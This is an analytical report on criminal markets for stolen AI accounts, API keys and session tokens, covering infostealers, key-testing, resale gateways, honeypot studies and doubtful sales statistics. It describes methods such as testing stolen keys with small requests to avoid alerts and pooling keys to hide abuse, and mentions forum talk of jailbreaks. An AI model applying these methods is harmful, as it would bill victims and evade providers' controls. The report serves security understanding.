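# Criminal markets for stolen AI models and credentials: size, buyers and detectability

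## What is traded and how a sale works

Criminals sell stolen access to commercial AI models, and sometimes the models themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on computers they control and charge for their use, either through a monthly chatbot subscription or by the amount of text a customer's software sends and receives. Either way, a secret identifies the paying customer, and anyone who copies it can use the model at that customer's expense.

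The best-known word for this kind of theft, "LLMjacking", dates from May 2024, when *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who had stolen a victim's cloud credentials and tried to run Anthropic's Claude models with them. Brucato's employer, the cloud-security company Sysdig, coined the term from "LLM" (large language model, the technology behind chatbots) and "cryptojacking", the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on hijacked computers. The term has since broadened. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), also for Sysdig, includes the use of model servers that their owners left open to the internet, which requires no stolen credentials. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, includes the sale of stolen chatbot logins, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Two figures for "LLMjacking" may therefore measure different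 things.

### The goods

The simplest product is a chatbot login, the email address and password for somebody's ChatGPT or Claude account. The owner has normally paid a flat monthly fee, so a buyer uses up the owner's allowance without running up much of a bill. A password alone often fails, because many accounts also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, lists prompts, uploaded files, source code and legal drafts among the things an account may contain. Buyers on criminal forums pay little for a private person's AI account and more for a company's, a Google analyst told journalists in Warsaw, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. The contents of the accounts may be part of the reason.

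A session token is a string of data that a website stores in the browser when somebody logs in. The site then treats any browser that presents the string as already logged in, so a thief who copies it needs neither the password nor the second proof. The drawback for the buyer is that tokens expire. In *Signing in without actually signing in*, analysts at Okta, which sells login software, examined a batch of stolen browser data that criminals released in August 2026. On the day of release, most of the Google tokens were still unexpired, but most of the Anthropic ones had expired.

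An API key does a similar job for software (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program calls another). A developer puts this secret string into a program, and the provider bills the program's usage to the account that issued the key. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* likens it to a credit card number. Providers charge for API use by the token, here meaning a fragment of a word rather than a session token, so a stolen key can cost its owner far more than a stolen subscription, up to any spending limit. An ordinary key also works until somebody deletes it.

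A stolen cloud account gives a thief even more access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also host AI models, which customers can call once they have enabled the service. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports several break-ins, handled by Google's investigators, in which attackers turned on AI services that the victim had switched off. Some intruders set up backdoor accounts, one of them disguised as an internal billing tool. One group tried to generate further API keys, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Deleting the originally stolen credential may therefore not end the theft. Everyone on the account shares one quota, and Brucato points out that heavy use by intruders can lock the owner out.

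A buyer who subscribes to a resale gateway never handles the stolen secret. A gateway is a service that pools many keys or accounts and sells access through one address. Google's investigators call the criminal ones "LLM mixers", and academic researchers write of "relays" and "shadow APIs". The gateway issues the customer its own key and forwards each request through one of the accounts in its pool. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 relays that makes no claim about stolen access, explains that a relay decrypts each request before passing it on, so its operator can read the text, change it, or send it to a different model from the one the customer paid for.

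Criminals can also trade the model itself or its source code. A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn a question into an answer, and anyone with a copy and powerful enough computers can run it without the developer. Source code alone is less useful to a buyer, because the programs that train and run a model do not contain the weights. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, reports that forum users are moving towards open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These are weaker than the best commercial systems, but they run on the user's own machine, and no provider can cut off access. Their availability limits what a stolen model is worth unless it is clearly better.

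| What the buyer gets | Who pays for the use | Can the provider switch it off? | Can two buyers use it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot login | The subscriber, usually through a flat fee | Yes, by closing the account or forcing a new password | Yes, though either can lock the other out by changing the password |
| Session token | The subscriber | Yes, by logging the user out | Yes, until it expires |
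| API key | The key's owner, by amount used | Yes, and the owner can delete it | Yes, within the owner's limits |
| Cloud account with AI services | The account's owner, by amount used | Yes, but intruders may have added keys of their own | Yes, within one quota |
| Gateway subscription | The subscriber pays the gateway; the owners of the pooled accounts, or a provider's free-credit scheme, bear the cost | Only the accounts behind it | Yes, many can |
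| Stolen weights or source code | The buyer, who supplies the computers | No | Yes, each with a full copy |

A provider can revoke stolen access, but not copied weights or code. Even so, stolen access may stay valid because nobody revokes it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of secrets valid in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026. That figure covers passwords and keys of every kind, and GitGuardian sells software that looks for them, but it is consistent with owners not knowing that their keys have leaked.

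All of these goods can serve more than one buyer, so exclusivity depends on the seller keeping their word. In a private sale, the seller promises the buyer that nobody else will get the item, while in an open sale anyone who pays gets a copy. Selling an API key to more buyers tends to shorten its life, because all their use goes on one bill, which the owner may notice. But a copy of a model's weights works just as well no matter how many other people have one.

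### One key, from theft to revocation

One way thieves get API keys for commercial AI models is with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. It often comes hidden in something the victim wanted. One machine in Okta's batch, in Israel, belonged to someone who had downloaded a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*. Newer infostealers also search the settings files of AI tools, where developers tend to leave keys in plain text. The thief bundles everything copied from one machine into a stealer log. Vendors sell these logs by weekly or monthly subscription and give some away as advertising.

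The other common method, which needs no malware, is to search GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and similar sites for keys that developers have left in publicly uploaded code. GitGuardian partly blames set-up guides for AI tools, which often recommend pasting keys into configuration files.

Most of this stolen data is useless to someone who wants AI access, so it has to be filtered and tested. Filtering programs pick out the credentials for AI services from the logs, and other programs test which ones still work and what they allow. The script that Brucato recovered could check credentials for ten AI services without running any real queries. Google's investigators encountered a group that tested keys from public GitHub code with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. Such testing adds almost nothing to the owner's bill, although Brucato notes that cloud logs do record it.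 Some sellers leave the testing to their customers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports advertisements that offer stolen session tokens together with the software for testing them.

A working key may go straight to a buyer, or to a gateway operator, who adds it to a pool. Pooling software is easy to get. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, identified 17 unofficial resale services, 11 of which ran on open-source systems for managing keys and redistributing access. These services were not necessarily selling stolen access. In the criminal version, Google's investigators describe one group breaking into companies and another running the gateway, though one person could do both.

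The seller advertises, takes the money and handles complaints, and is often the gateway operator under another name. Because access can be cut off at any time, sellers compete on how they compensate buyers when that happens. Some promise free replacement credentials if the provider blocks an account, according to LB.ua. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that Okta's analysts found Telegram sellers offering round-the-clock customer support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. The buyer, who may be a criminal or a programmer looking for a lower price, pays and starts sending requests, and the charges appear on the developer's account.

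The key stops working when the developer notices and deletes it, or when the provider cuts it off. A key leaked in public code may be cut off sooner. GitHub (2024) announced in August 2024 that it would forward any Claude keys it found in public repositories to Anthropic, which deactivates them and notifies the owner. No such alert follows when a key is copied from an infected laptop, unless the employer monitors stealer logs for its own staff. A gateway's customers experience revocation as an outage. Help Net Security reports that one gateway announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which Google's investigators attributed to victims revoking keys. The operator needs a new key to restore service, so it becomes a repeat customer of the thief.

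### Where the trade happens

Sellers in this market use messaging apps and public websites as well as the "dark web", the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software such as the Tor browser. ReliaQuest drew its evidence from criminal forums, including a prominent Russian-language one, where it saw a seller offering accounts from schemes that AI companies reserve for vetted security professionals. The stealer logs that Okta examined came from a channel on Telegram, an ordinary messaging app. Morin describes a marketplace that sold hijacked access through Telegram and Discord, a chat service, and took payment by PayPal as well as in cryptocurrency. Other sellers run public websites, and Kirk writes that many of these look so professional that some customers don't realise they are breaking a provider's terms.

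Much of the wider trade in fake accounts and fraud tools takes place on open forums, social networks and normal websites, according to Okta. A company that monitors only criminal forums will miss sales in private chats and on public sites, and one that reads mainly English and Russian will miss many more. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* judges that Chinese-language offers outnumber the English-language criminal ones and operate on a much larger scale. Some of those sellers advertise on Taobao, a mainstream Chinese shopping platform.

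### Theft and the grey market

Many of these cheap offers involve no stolen login. Cloud companies give new customers free credit; in July 2026 Amazon offered $100, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. An operator who opens or buys many such accounts can pool the credit and sell it through a gateway at a fraction of the official price. The company that gave the credit away bears the cost. Other resellers buy access normally and pass it to people in countries where the provider does not sell, such as China. Zhang and colleagues note that official terms of service prohibit reselling or redistributing keys, so this also breaks the contract.

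Whether a sale involves theft or belongs to the grey market depends on whose account is charged and whether its owner agreed. Grey-market sales can still be harmful or illegal. Farming credit usually means registering under invented identities, which can be fraud, and Okta describes the field as gray and "often illegal". Sellers use the distinction as a selling point. One offered Okta's analysts a "created" account with an AI video service for $40 and said that it would last longer than a hacked one, presumably because a hacked account has an owner who complains. The account did not deliver what the seller had promised, and BreachForums, a well-known criminal forum, had already banned the seller for cheating customers.

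A gateway that runs on stolen keys looks the same from the outside as one that runs on farmed free credit. Google's investigators traced stolen keys from a victim into one gateway, which charged about $60 a month for what would legitimately cost $100 to $250. They also argued that the gateway could make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. However, a service in Okta's study offered steeper discounts and attributed them to free credit, so the traced keys are better evidence than the price.

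### Who reports on the trade

Most public knowledge of this market comes from companies that sell protection against it. Brucato's article includes a detection rule for Sysdig's customers, and Okta's studies recommend Okta's products. Google sells security services and is also one of the providers whose models the thieves resell. These companies see break-ins that outsiders don't, but they choose which ones to publish and benefit from reporting large numbers. Brucato's best-known figure, a cost to the victim of over $46,000 a day, is a worst-case calculation. It assumes that an attacker runs Claude 2 at its full quota in four regions around the clock, and Brucato reports no actual bill of that size.

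Some vendors are more cautious. Rapid7 warns that the criminal AI market is full of hype and says advertised prices are only indicative. ReliaQuest says it could not fully verify the claims of the seller offering security professionals' accounts. The two university teams have no product to sell, but they approached resale services as customers, and neither could see where a service got its accounts. Wu and colleagues also excluded relays that accepted only cryptocurrency, which probably removed some of the services most likely to deal in stolen keys.

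## Counts of stolen logins, listings and sales

Security companies measure this trade by counting the logins that malware collects, the offers and discussion on forums, and the sales that criminal marketplaces record. A thief may never offer a stolen login for sale, and a seller may never find a buyer, so counts of stolen data far exceed the number of purchases. Companies have published many counts of stolen data and forum discussion but few of sales, and most of the sales figures come from one firm.

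### Logins found in stealer logs

The oldest widely quoted figure comes from Group-IB, a security company based in Singapore. In June 2023 it reported that the stealer logs on criminal markets between June 2022 and May 2023 held saved ChatGPT logins from 101,134 infected devices. ChatGPT opened to the public only at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of these logins must come from the second half of that period.

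The figure is a count of devices. A computer infected with an infostealer was included even if its browser held only a saved login for a free ChatGPT account. Apart from the owner's past conversations, a free account gives a buyer very little that they couldn't get by signing up. A device also stays in the count after the owner changes the stolen password.

IBM, which sells security services too, put the number of stolen ChatGPT credentials above 300,000 in its annual threat report for 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *IBM X-Force 2026* (2026), a secondary account. That is about three times Group-IB's figure from less than three years earlier, but IBM counted credentials and Group-IB counted devices. ChatGPT's audience also grew several times over in the meantime, so more of its logins would have turned up on infected computers even if thieves had no interest in them. Intelligibberish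 describes the 300,000 as harvested and sold, although a log can be listed for sale without anyone buying it.

Sellers have claimed far larger numbers. In February 2025 a member of BreachForums offered access to 20 million OpenAI accounts, which suggested that somebody had broken into OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of a breach. The security company KELA checked the sample of logins that the seller had posted and found all of them in its own archive of stealer logs. The seller had apparently collected old logs, and a small sample of recycled logins does not support a total of 20 million. The claim was also about 200 times what Group-IB had found in a year and more than 60 times IBM's later count, which alone was reason to doubt it.

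Okta's study of the logs that criminals released in August 2026 covers far fewer computers but is more informative, because the analysts examined and sorted the logs' contents. The batch held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched it with pattern-matching rules and TruffleHog, an open-source program that looks for secrets, and counted the session tokens for each service.

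| Service | Machines with a token | Different tokens | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft, all services | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |
| Amazon, including the shop | 245 | 349 | 254 |
| Character.ai (chatbot characters) | 34 | 38 | 31 |
| Cursor (coding assistant) | 26 | 32 | 16 |

Okta concluded that most of the machines had AI-related session tokens, but that is true only because Google tokens are counted. One Google login covers email, documents and the Gemini chatbot, so a Google token on an infected computer may show only that its owner uses Google. The same goes for Microsoft and Amazon. The Anthropic row is a better guide, since people log in to Anthropic only to use its AI. About 7% of the machines had Anthropic tokens, and fewer than a third of those tokens were unexpired.

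OpenAI is missing from the table because it stores its logins in a different, encrypted format. Okta found 2,937 tokens in that format, most of them OpenAI's, and another 555 in a related format that probably belonged to AI services. Across the two formats, 1,843 tokens had not expired. These figures are upper limits on what a buyer could have used, because Okta went by expiry dates and a token can stop working earlier if the owner logs out or the provider ends the session.

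API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24 that still worked, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq (which runs other developers' models on its own chips) and OpenRouter (a legitimate service that gives access to many models through one account). At most one machine in 245 had a working key.

Infostealers infected 11.1 million machines in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*. The figure appears to come from Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence on criminal markets. If Okta's batch were typical, a year's infections would yield around 45,000 working AI keys, but it probably isn't. The vendor gave these logs away as advertising and had a strong incentive to keep the best ones for paying subscribers, who may have used up some of the keys or gotten them disabled before the release. The batch may also contain few professional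 developers, the people most likely to have keys, because the malware reached its victims through doctored games. Most of these biases suggest that 45,000 is low for freshly stolen logs, but a single batch can't show by how much.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that Google's investigators found an exposed server running "Recon", a system its operator used to organise, test and manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets. These included API keys for cloud and AI services, but the total covers every kind of secret and the article does not break it down. The figure matters mainly because of how the operator got the secrets. AI agents can search the internet for weak servers and take the secrets stored there. In a separate break-in that Google's investigators handled in the spring of 2026, an attacker used an AI coding assistant to plan,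 build and run such a campaign in under six hours, collecting thousands of credentials from other organisations. Counts of stealer logs do not include secrets taken in this way.

### Offers and forum talk

Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums for its clients, studied hundreds of posts from fraud communities, according to Fixed Intel's *Paid AI Accounts Are Now a Hot Underground Commodity*, a copy of Flare's article. The sellers offered ChatGPT Plus and Pro, Claude Pro, Perplexity Pro, API access, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant together with Office 365 accounts. Another copy, on Digitpatrox, adds that some sellers bundled several services into one offer, and that Flare could not always verify promises such as "no limits" or "full API access". The origin of the accounts is not clear from the posts, so an unknown share of them are grey-market offers.

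The number of posts is a poor measure of the market's size, because one post can advertise ten thousand accounts and a seller with a single account can post the same offer on ten forums. Some posts offer accounts or services that the seller doesn't have. Sophos, another security company, described two newly registered forum users, one selling API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and the other an "unlimited" AI service. Both quickly attracted interest, and other users vouched for them, but on an anonymous forum a seller can write those endorsements from a second account. Rapid7 found that many criminal AI services are short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names, so a count of offers over several months will include many that had already closed.

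Google's researchers reported in September 2026 that the numbers of sellers and would-be buyers of AI accounts had both risen dramatically that year on the dark-web forums they monitor. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, people mostly wanted accounts for commercial models such as Claude and Gemini, and for coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Google is unusually well placed to observe this market, but ITmedia's article includes no figures for buyers or sellers, and "dramatically" could describe any increase from a doubling upwards.

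Bitsight, which sells assessments of companies' security, counted mentions of AI topics in thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that discussion of AI grew by 45% over the period. Mentions of three newer subjects grew by 67%: AI agents, the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to other software), and attacks that hide instructions in material a model will read. Discussion of "jailbreaking", or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, grew by roughly three quarters and remained the biggest AI topic.

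Bitsight also ran the same count on ordinary criminal vocabulary, a useful check that most such studies leave out. Mentions of phishing fell by 8.5% and mentions of ransomware by 49%, so the growth in AI talk does not come from the forums getting busier. Takedowns and moves to closed channels probably explain part of the ransomware drop. Sellers of AI accounts can move to closed channels too, and the count would then miss them.

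Very little of this talk is about buying or selling access. A member who asks how to jailbreak a chatbot, or boasts of writing code with one, adds as much to the total as someone selling keys. One post advertised a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, but it counts as only one mention among thousands. Bitsight's figures are good evidence that criminals have become more interested in AI, but they are weak evidence of how many logins criminals sell.

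Counts of criminal discussion also vary widely with the method. Flashpoint found that AI-related discussion on criminal channels rose by about 1,500% in a single month, from some 362,000 mentions to over six million, according to Machine Herald's *Flashpoint Report Finds Agentic AI Discussions on Criminal Forums Surged 1,500 Percent* (2026), a news summary written by an AI model. Bitsight's 45% covers about half a year. A real sixteenfold increase in one month is hard to believe. A new source, a burst of automated posting or a wider list of search terms would easily produce such a jump.

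Flashpoint's midyear report found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first six months of 2026, out of 3.9 petabytes of collected material, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). That averages under four million posts a month, fewer than the six million in the earlier peak. The two figures don't show whether activity rose or fell, because the newer one counts only toolkits and the earlier one counted all talk of AI.

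### Prices

Advertised prices are easier to compare than posts, and they give some idea of what a stolen account is worth. eSentire, a company that monitors clients' networks for attacks, found a seller renting out "shared" ChatGPT Plus accounts for $6.99 a month or $34.99 a year. The buyer would share the account with its original owner, presumably without the owner's knowledge, and the seller promised to sell each account only once. The official price is $20 a month, so the discount was about 65% for a month and 85% for a year.

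Those discounts are typical. Kirk found access offered at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices, and Google's researchers saw discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost about $200 a month, which a 97% discount would cut to $6. That was the largest discount the researchers saw, so the average will be lower. Bitsight also noted a reseller advertising GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, against $1.12 from the model's developer. Anyone may legally download and run GLM, so the reseller may not need stolen keys to offer that 95% discount.

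Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, that the average price of AI accounts on criminal marketplaces had more than doubled during 2026. Two press accounts of the finding give no dollar figure and differ on what the average covers. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, refers to marketplace prices, while ITmedia refers to transaction prices. Asking prices can differ a good deal from prices paid in a market where much of the stock doesn't work.

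At least three things could have doubled the average price, and all three have probably contributed. The most obvious is that demand has outrun supply. Google's researchers support this explanation, and pointed to the cost of powerful models as one of the main obstacles for criminals who want to use AI. Sellers may also now offer more of the expensive products, such as $200 subscriptions and coding agents, which would raise the average even if no single product costs more. Official prices have also gone up, according to Okta, and the prices of stolen goods tend to follow those of the real thing. A rising average price suggests that buyers want these accounts and that sellers can't produce unlimited numbers of good ones, but it doesn't measure how many are sold.

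### Sales that Kasada tracked

The most direct measurements come from Kasada, which sells bot-blocking software and monitors criminal marketplaces for stolen accounts, including those for shops, streaming services and payment companies. Kasada (2026) reported that buyers on these marketplaces bought an average of 3,845 paid AI accounts a day in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a day three months earlier. Kasada called this a 640-fold increase "against essentially flat supply" and took it as a sign that criminals had moved from trying AI out to depending on it.

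Kasada's starting figure of six a day looks too low. eSentire had earlier estimated that criminals were selling more than 400 AI account credentials every day, mostly from infected computers of corporate users, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*. The two companies watch different markets, and eSentire included logins inside stealer logs while Kasada counted paid accounts. Even so, six a day can't have been close to the whole trade in late 2025. It covered only the part that passed through the marketplaces Kasada watched and fit the label Kasada was using at the time.

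The end point is more doubtful, because Kasada's next report does not support it. Kasada's *Q2 2026 Threat Report* (2026) recorded a little over 14,000 AI account sales in the second quarter, close to 94% of them for ChatGPT products, at prices from $7 to $60. That is about 154 a day, some 96% below the previous quarter's rate of 3,845. Kasada described the change as a spike that had settled into "a steady, high-volume market". This description plays down the fall, although 154 a day is still some 25 times the figure for late 2025.

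One possible explanation for the jump is that Kasada changed which marketplaces or sellers it watched. Adding one busy marketplace, or one seller with a large stock, would multiply recorded sales even if nobody bought more. A change in labels could do the same, because sellers write their own descriptions and Kasada has to decide which listings count as paid AI accounts. For example, an Office 365 account that comes with Copilot, like those in Flare's posts, could be counted as either an AI account or an ordinary Microsoft account.

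Two details count against both explanations, at least in their simple form. If Kasada had added marketplaces or widened its definition, the number of AI accounts on offer should have grown along with sales, but Kasada says it hardly changed. The sellers also stayed largely the same between the first two quarters. Kasada tracked 6,189 active sellers of all kinds of accounts in the first quarter and 6,076 in the second, and 97.6% carried over. It published no similar comparison for the turn of the year, when sales jumped.

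A burst of bulk buying fits better. A single listing can stand for thousands of accounts, so supply measured in listings could stay flat while one or two sellers unloaded a large batch, perhaps of cheap accounts created with free trials. The buyer could be one gateway operator stocking a pool, and such a burst would end quickly. This is a guess, because Kasada's summaries do not explain how it recognises a sale or whether it counts supply in listings or accounts. The 3,845 may also not be a quarterly average. Kasada's post calls it one, but Kasada's *Q1 2026 Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a rise "from 6 per day to 3,845 in Q1", which could also mean a rate reached only at the end of March.

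Kasada's other totals are also hard to reconcile. The following figures cover accounts of every kind and were published in three successive reports, starting with the *Q4 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* and ending with the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) for the second quarter.

| Report | What Kasada counted | Number | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025, in a review of the year | Accounts sold | About 13 million | $151 million; median price $6 |
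| First quarter 2026, blog post | Sales with a tag such as "verified" | 13.2 million | $24.6 million |
| First quarter 2026, report page | Stolen accounts traded | Over 564,000 | $1.2 million |
| Second quarter 2026, report page | Stolen accounts for sale | Over 11.7 million | No total |

Kasada gives 564,000 sales for the first quarter of 2026 on one of its pages and more than 13 million on another. The smaller number covers stolen accounts. The larger one covers accounts that sellers had tagged as "verified", as having passed an identity check, or as having a second proof of login, and many of those may be accounts that fraudsters opened under invented names. That would explain the gap, but Kasada does not explicitly say so. A difference in what Kasada counted is also much more likely than a surge in trade to explain why its 13.2 million for early 2026 is about the same as its 13 million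 for all of 2025. A surge would mean that a year's sales now take place in three months, while the money fell by more than 80%.

The daily AI figure doesn't fit within the smaller total either. At 3,845 a day, 90 days would give about 346,000 AI accounts, or 61% of all the stolen accounts that Kasada saw traded in the quarter. If each had cost $7, the lowest price in the second quarter, buyers would have spent $2.4 million, twice what Kasada recorded for stolen accounts of every kind. So either that total excludes the AI accounts, or they were far cheaper than those on sale a few months later, or the daily figure does not apply to the whole quarter.

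### What the trade might turn over

Multiplying Kasada's first-quarter count of 346,000 AI accounts by a price gives a rough revenue figure, but not the size of the market. Kasada published no average price for AI accounts that quarter. The closest figure is the average for accounts tagged "verified", about $1.86 ($24.6 million divided by 13.2 million sales). At that price, the AI accounts would have brought in about $0.64 million. At $50 each, a plausible price for a good subscription that lasts, they would have brought in about $17 million.

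| Quarter | Accounts sold | Price assumed | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2026 | 346,000 | $1.86, average for "verified" accounts of all kinds | $0.64 million |
| First, 2026 | 346,000 | $7, lowest second-quarter AI price | $2.4 million |
| First, 2026 | 346,000 | $50 | $17 million |
| Second, 2026 | 14,000 | $7, lowest AI price | $0.1 million |
| Second, 2026 | 14,000 | $60, highest AI price | $0.84 million |

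The second-quarter rows are more reliable because both the number of sales and the range of prices are for AI accounts. They imply that trade on the marketplaces Kasada watches was worth between $100,000 and $840,000 over three months. The true value is likely to be well inside that range, since the sales were not all at the lowest price or all at the highest. The first-quarter rows differ by a factor of 27, entirely because of the price. If the number of accounts is also wrong by a factor of ten or more, as the second-quarter figures suggest it may be, the range is too wide to be useful.

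Sales counts have faults that better price data would not fix, the most obvious being double counting. A thief can sell the same login to several buyers, and a buyer can resell it, so one stolen account can produce three or four sales. Several vendors may also offer the same stealer log as new. These repeat sales inflate estimates of how many people have lost an account, but they belong in estimates of what criminals earn.

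Dead accounts cause a different error. Many buyers pay for a login that has already stopped working, and some sellers replace it for free. If a tracker counts every account that changes hands as a sale, it includes these replacements, and multiplying the count by price overstates what sellers earned. Counting only payments understates how many accounts were in use.

Fraud can inflate the count. If a seller takes $50 and sends nothing, the $50 is turnover, but no stolen access has been sold. Sellers can also invent sales to look trustworthy, and a marketplace that advertises its sales volume has a motive to let them. Kasada sees only what the marketplace shows, and it can't trace the payment or test the account.

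The biggest gap is the trade that no company monitors. Kasada monitors marketplaces, so it misses private chats, Chinese shopping platforms and any standing arrangement between a thief and a gateway operator. No one has published an estimate of the share of all sales that takes place on the marketplaces, so Kasada's figures can't be scaled up to the whole market. A guess of 5% would give a total ten times as large as a guess of 50%. This is the main reason no total for the whole market, in dollars or in accounts, is defensible at present.

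The number of accounts would also be a poor guide to the harm. A working API key counts as one sale at most, but Help Net Security reported that one victim's bill from such a key came close to a million dollars. That is more than the highest estimate for all the AI sales Kasada tracked in the second quarter. Counts of accounts sold also leave out gateways' subscription revenue. At the $60 a month that one gateway charges, a thousand subscribers would bring in $180,000 a quarter, more than the lowest estimate for the marketplaces Kasada tracked.

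## Resale services observed from inside

Gateway operators publish little reliable information about themselves. Researchers have instead put fake AI servers online to see who would try to use them, read status pages that operators left open by mistake, and posed as buyers.

### How a gateway spreads requests

In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found that almost all the resale services examined ran on one of two free, open-source programs, one-api and new-api. Lenhard had earlier worked as an engineer on a legitimate AI gateway, where people opened accounts in bulk to collect free credit and later also abused the support chatbot.

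The operator loads the program with keys or accounts from each AI provider. For each request, the program picks one, uses it to forward the request, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the customer's balance. The operator sets the price by multiplying the provider's official rate, usually by a small fraction.

Pooling accounts gets around the limits providers place on each one. It also keeps the service running when a provider closes an account, because the gateway sends the next request through another and the customer may never notice. To the provider, the accounts look like separate customers, and the requests come from the gateway's network address rather than the real customers' addresses. If some of the keys are stolen, each owner pays for only part of the gateway's traffic, so the extra charges may be small enough to miss.

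The software is legal, and many companies run one-api or new-api to share their own accounts among staff and track spending. Finding it on a server therefore doesn't prove that anyone is reselling access, let alone that the access is stolen.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar Security, which sells protection for companies' AI systems, ran a honeypot for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. The honeypot imitated carelessly configured AI servers. Typical mistakes include running a model server with no password, leaving a test system open to the internet, and putting a customer chatbot online without usage limits.

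*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that the honeypot recorded 35,000 "attack sessions" and traces some of the activity to a resale gateway called silver.inc. It divides the operation into three stages. Automated scanners first search the internet for exposed AI servers. A few hours later, a computer that Pillar ties to silver.inc tests those servers by trying dummy keys of the kind developers use in testing, checking which models are available and assessing the quality of their answers. The gateway then sells access to the public. It advertised models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price.

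The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others. The case for connecting the scanning to the testing rests on timing, because the tests followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average. Cohen and Fogel accept that silver.inc may have read the publicly available results of scanning services, in which case the scanners could belong to people unconnected to the shop.

The link between the testing and the shop is firmer. The testing computer's address fell in the same block of 256 internet addresses that hosted silver.inc, at a Dutch host with thousands of abuse complaints against it. However, a host that tolerates complaints attracts many criminals, so neighbouring addresses can belong to different ones. Cohen and Fogel also name an operator, "Hecker", mainly because the greeting on the gateway's administration page included that name. Silver.inc shared name servers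 and email settings with another service that critics had accused of attacking competitors. These details connect the alias to the shop but don't identify the person behind it.

Cohen and Fogel do not report any requests from paying silver.inc customers reaching the honeypot. Pillar could have checked for this by buying a subscription, sending distinctive questions through it and watching for them on the honeypot. Without that check, the resale of access to servers like the honeypot is a reasonable inference from the testing.

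Servers of the kind Pillar imitated mostly run open-weight models, and they can't supply Claude or ChatGPT unless their owners have connected them to a paid account. If silver.inc delivered commercial models from dozens of providers, much of its supply probably came from other sources, such as stolen keys or farmed credit.

The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, as Cohen and Fogel explain in a longer version of their report. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* mistakenly gives that figure as the size of a campaign led by Hecker. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and Pillar found no confirmed connection between that campaign and silver.inc. If the same share had applied throughout, the other groups together would account for about 14,000 sessions, and silver.inc for an unknown part of those. The total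 is also approximate, since Pillar's average of 972 sessions a day would reach 35,000 in 36 days, not 40.

A session is also only an attempt to connect, and many people make such attempts. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, logged over 91,000 sessions on its own fake AI server between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Two addresses sent tens of thousands of requests, some as simple as asking how many states there are in the US, to find out which models were answering. The senders were looking for badly configured gateways that would give free access to paid models. GreyNoise thought that some of this activity might be "grey-hat" work, unauthorised probing by people who don't necessarily intend to steal.

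Pillar's findings have had little independent checking. Morin's account of a marketplace on Telegram and Discord describes silver.inc, but it repeats Pillar's research and so does not confirm the findings. Hecker does not appear to have answered the accusation publicly. Silver.inc was still operating when Pillar published its report in January 2026. The research does not indicate how many customers it had.

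### Poison Claude and Ecomagent

Okta's analysts found more than half a dozen cheap AI services advertised on criminal forums and messaging apps, and examined two of them in detail. One, Poison Claude, sold access to several of Anthropic's Claude models. Its operators said openly on its website that they kept prices down by buying accounts that came with free cloud credit and pooling them. They charged customers 5% to 15% of Anthropic's official price per token.

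At those prices, $100 of free credit sells for $5 to $15. The operators could profit only if an account cost them less than that, which is possible if somebody creates accounts in bulk. Okta thought fraudulent registrations had probably supplied the accounts, but it did not trace any individual account. The explanation on the website may be true, but an operator with stolen keys would also have reason to give it.

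Poison Claude also sold monthly plans that limited the number of prompts but not their length. Customers paid in cryptocurrency, received a key and pointed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, at the gateway. Okta reported the service to Cloudflare, which was shielding the service's website and hiding the location of its servers. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against a second address that customers' software used.

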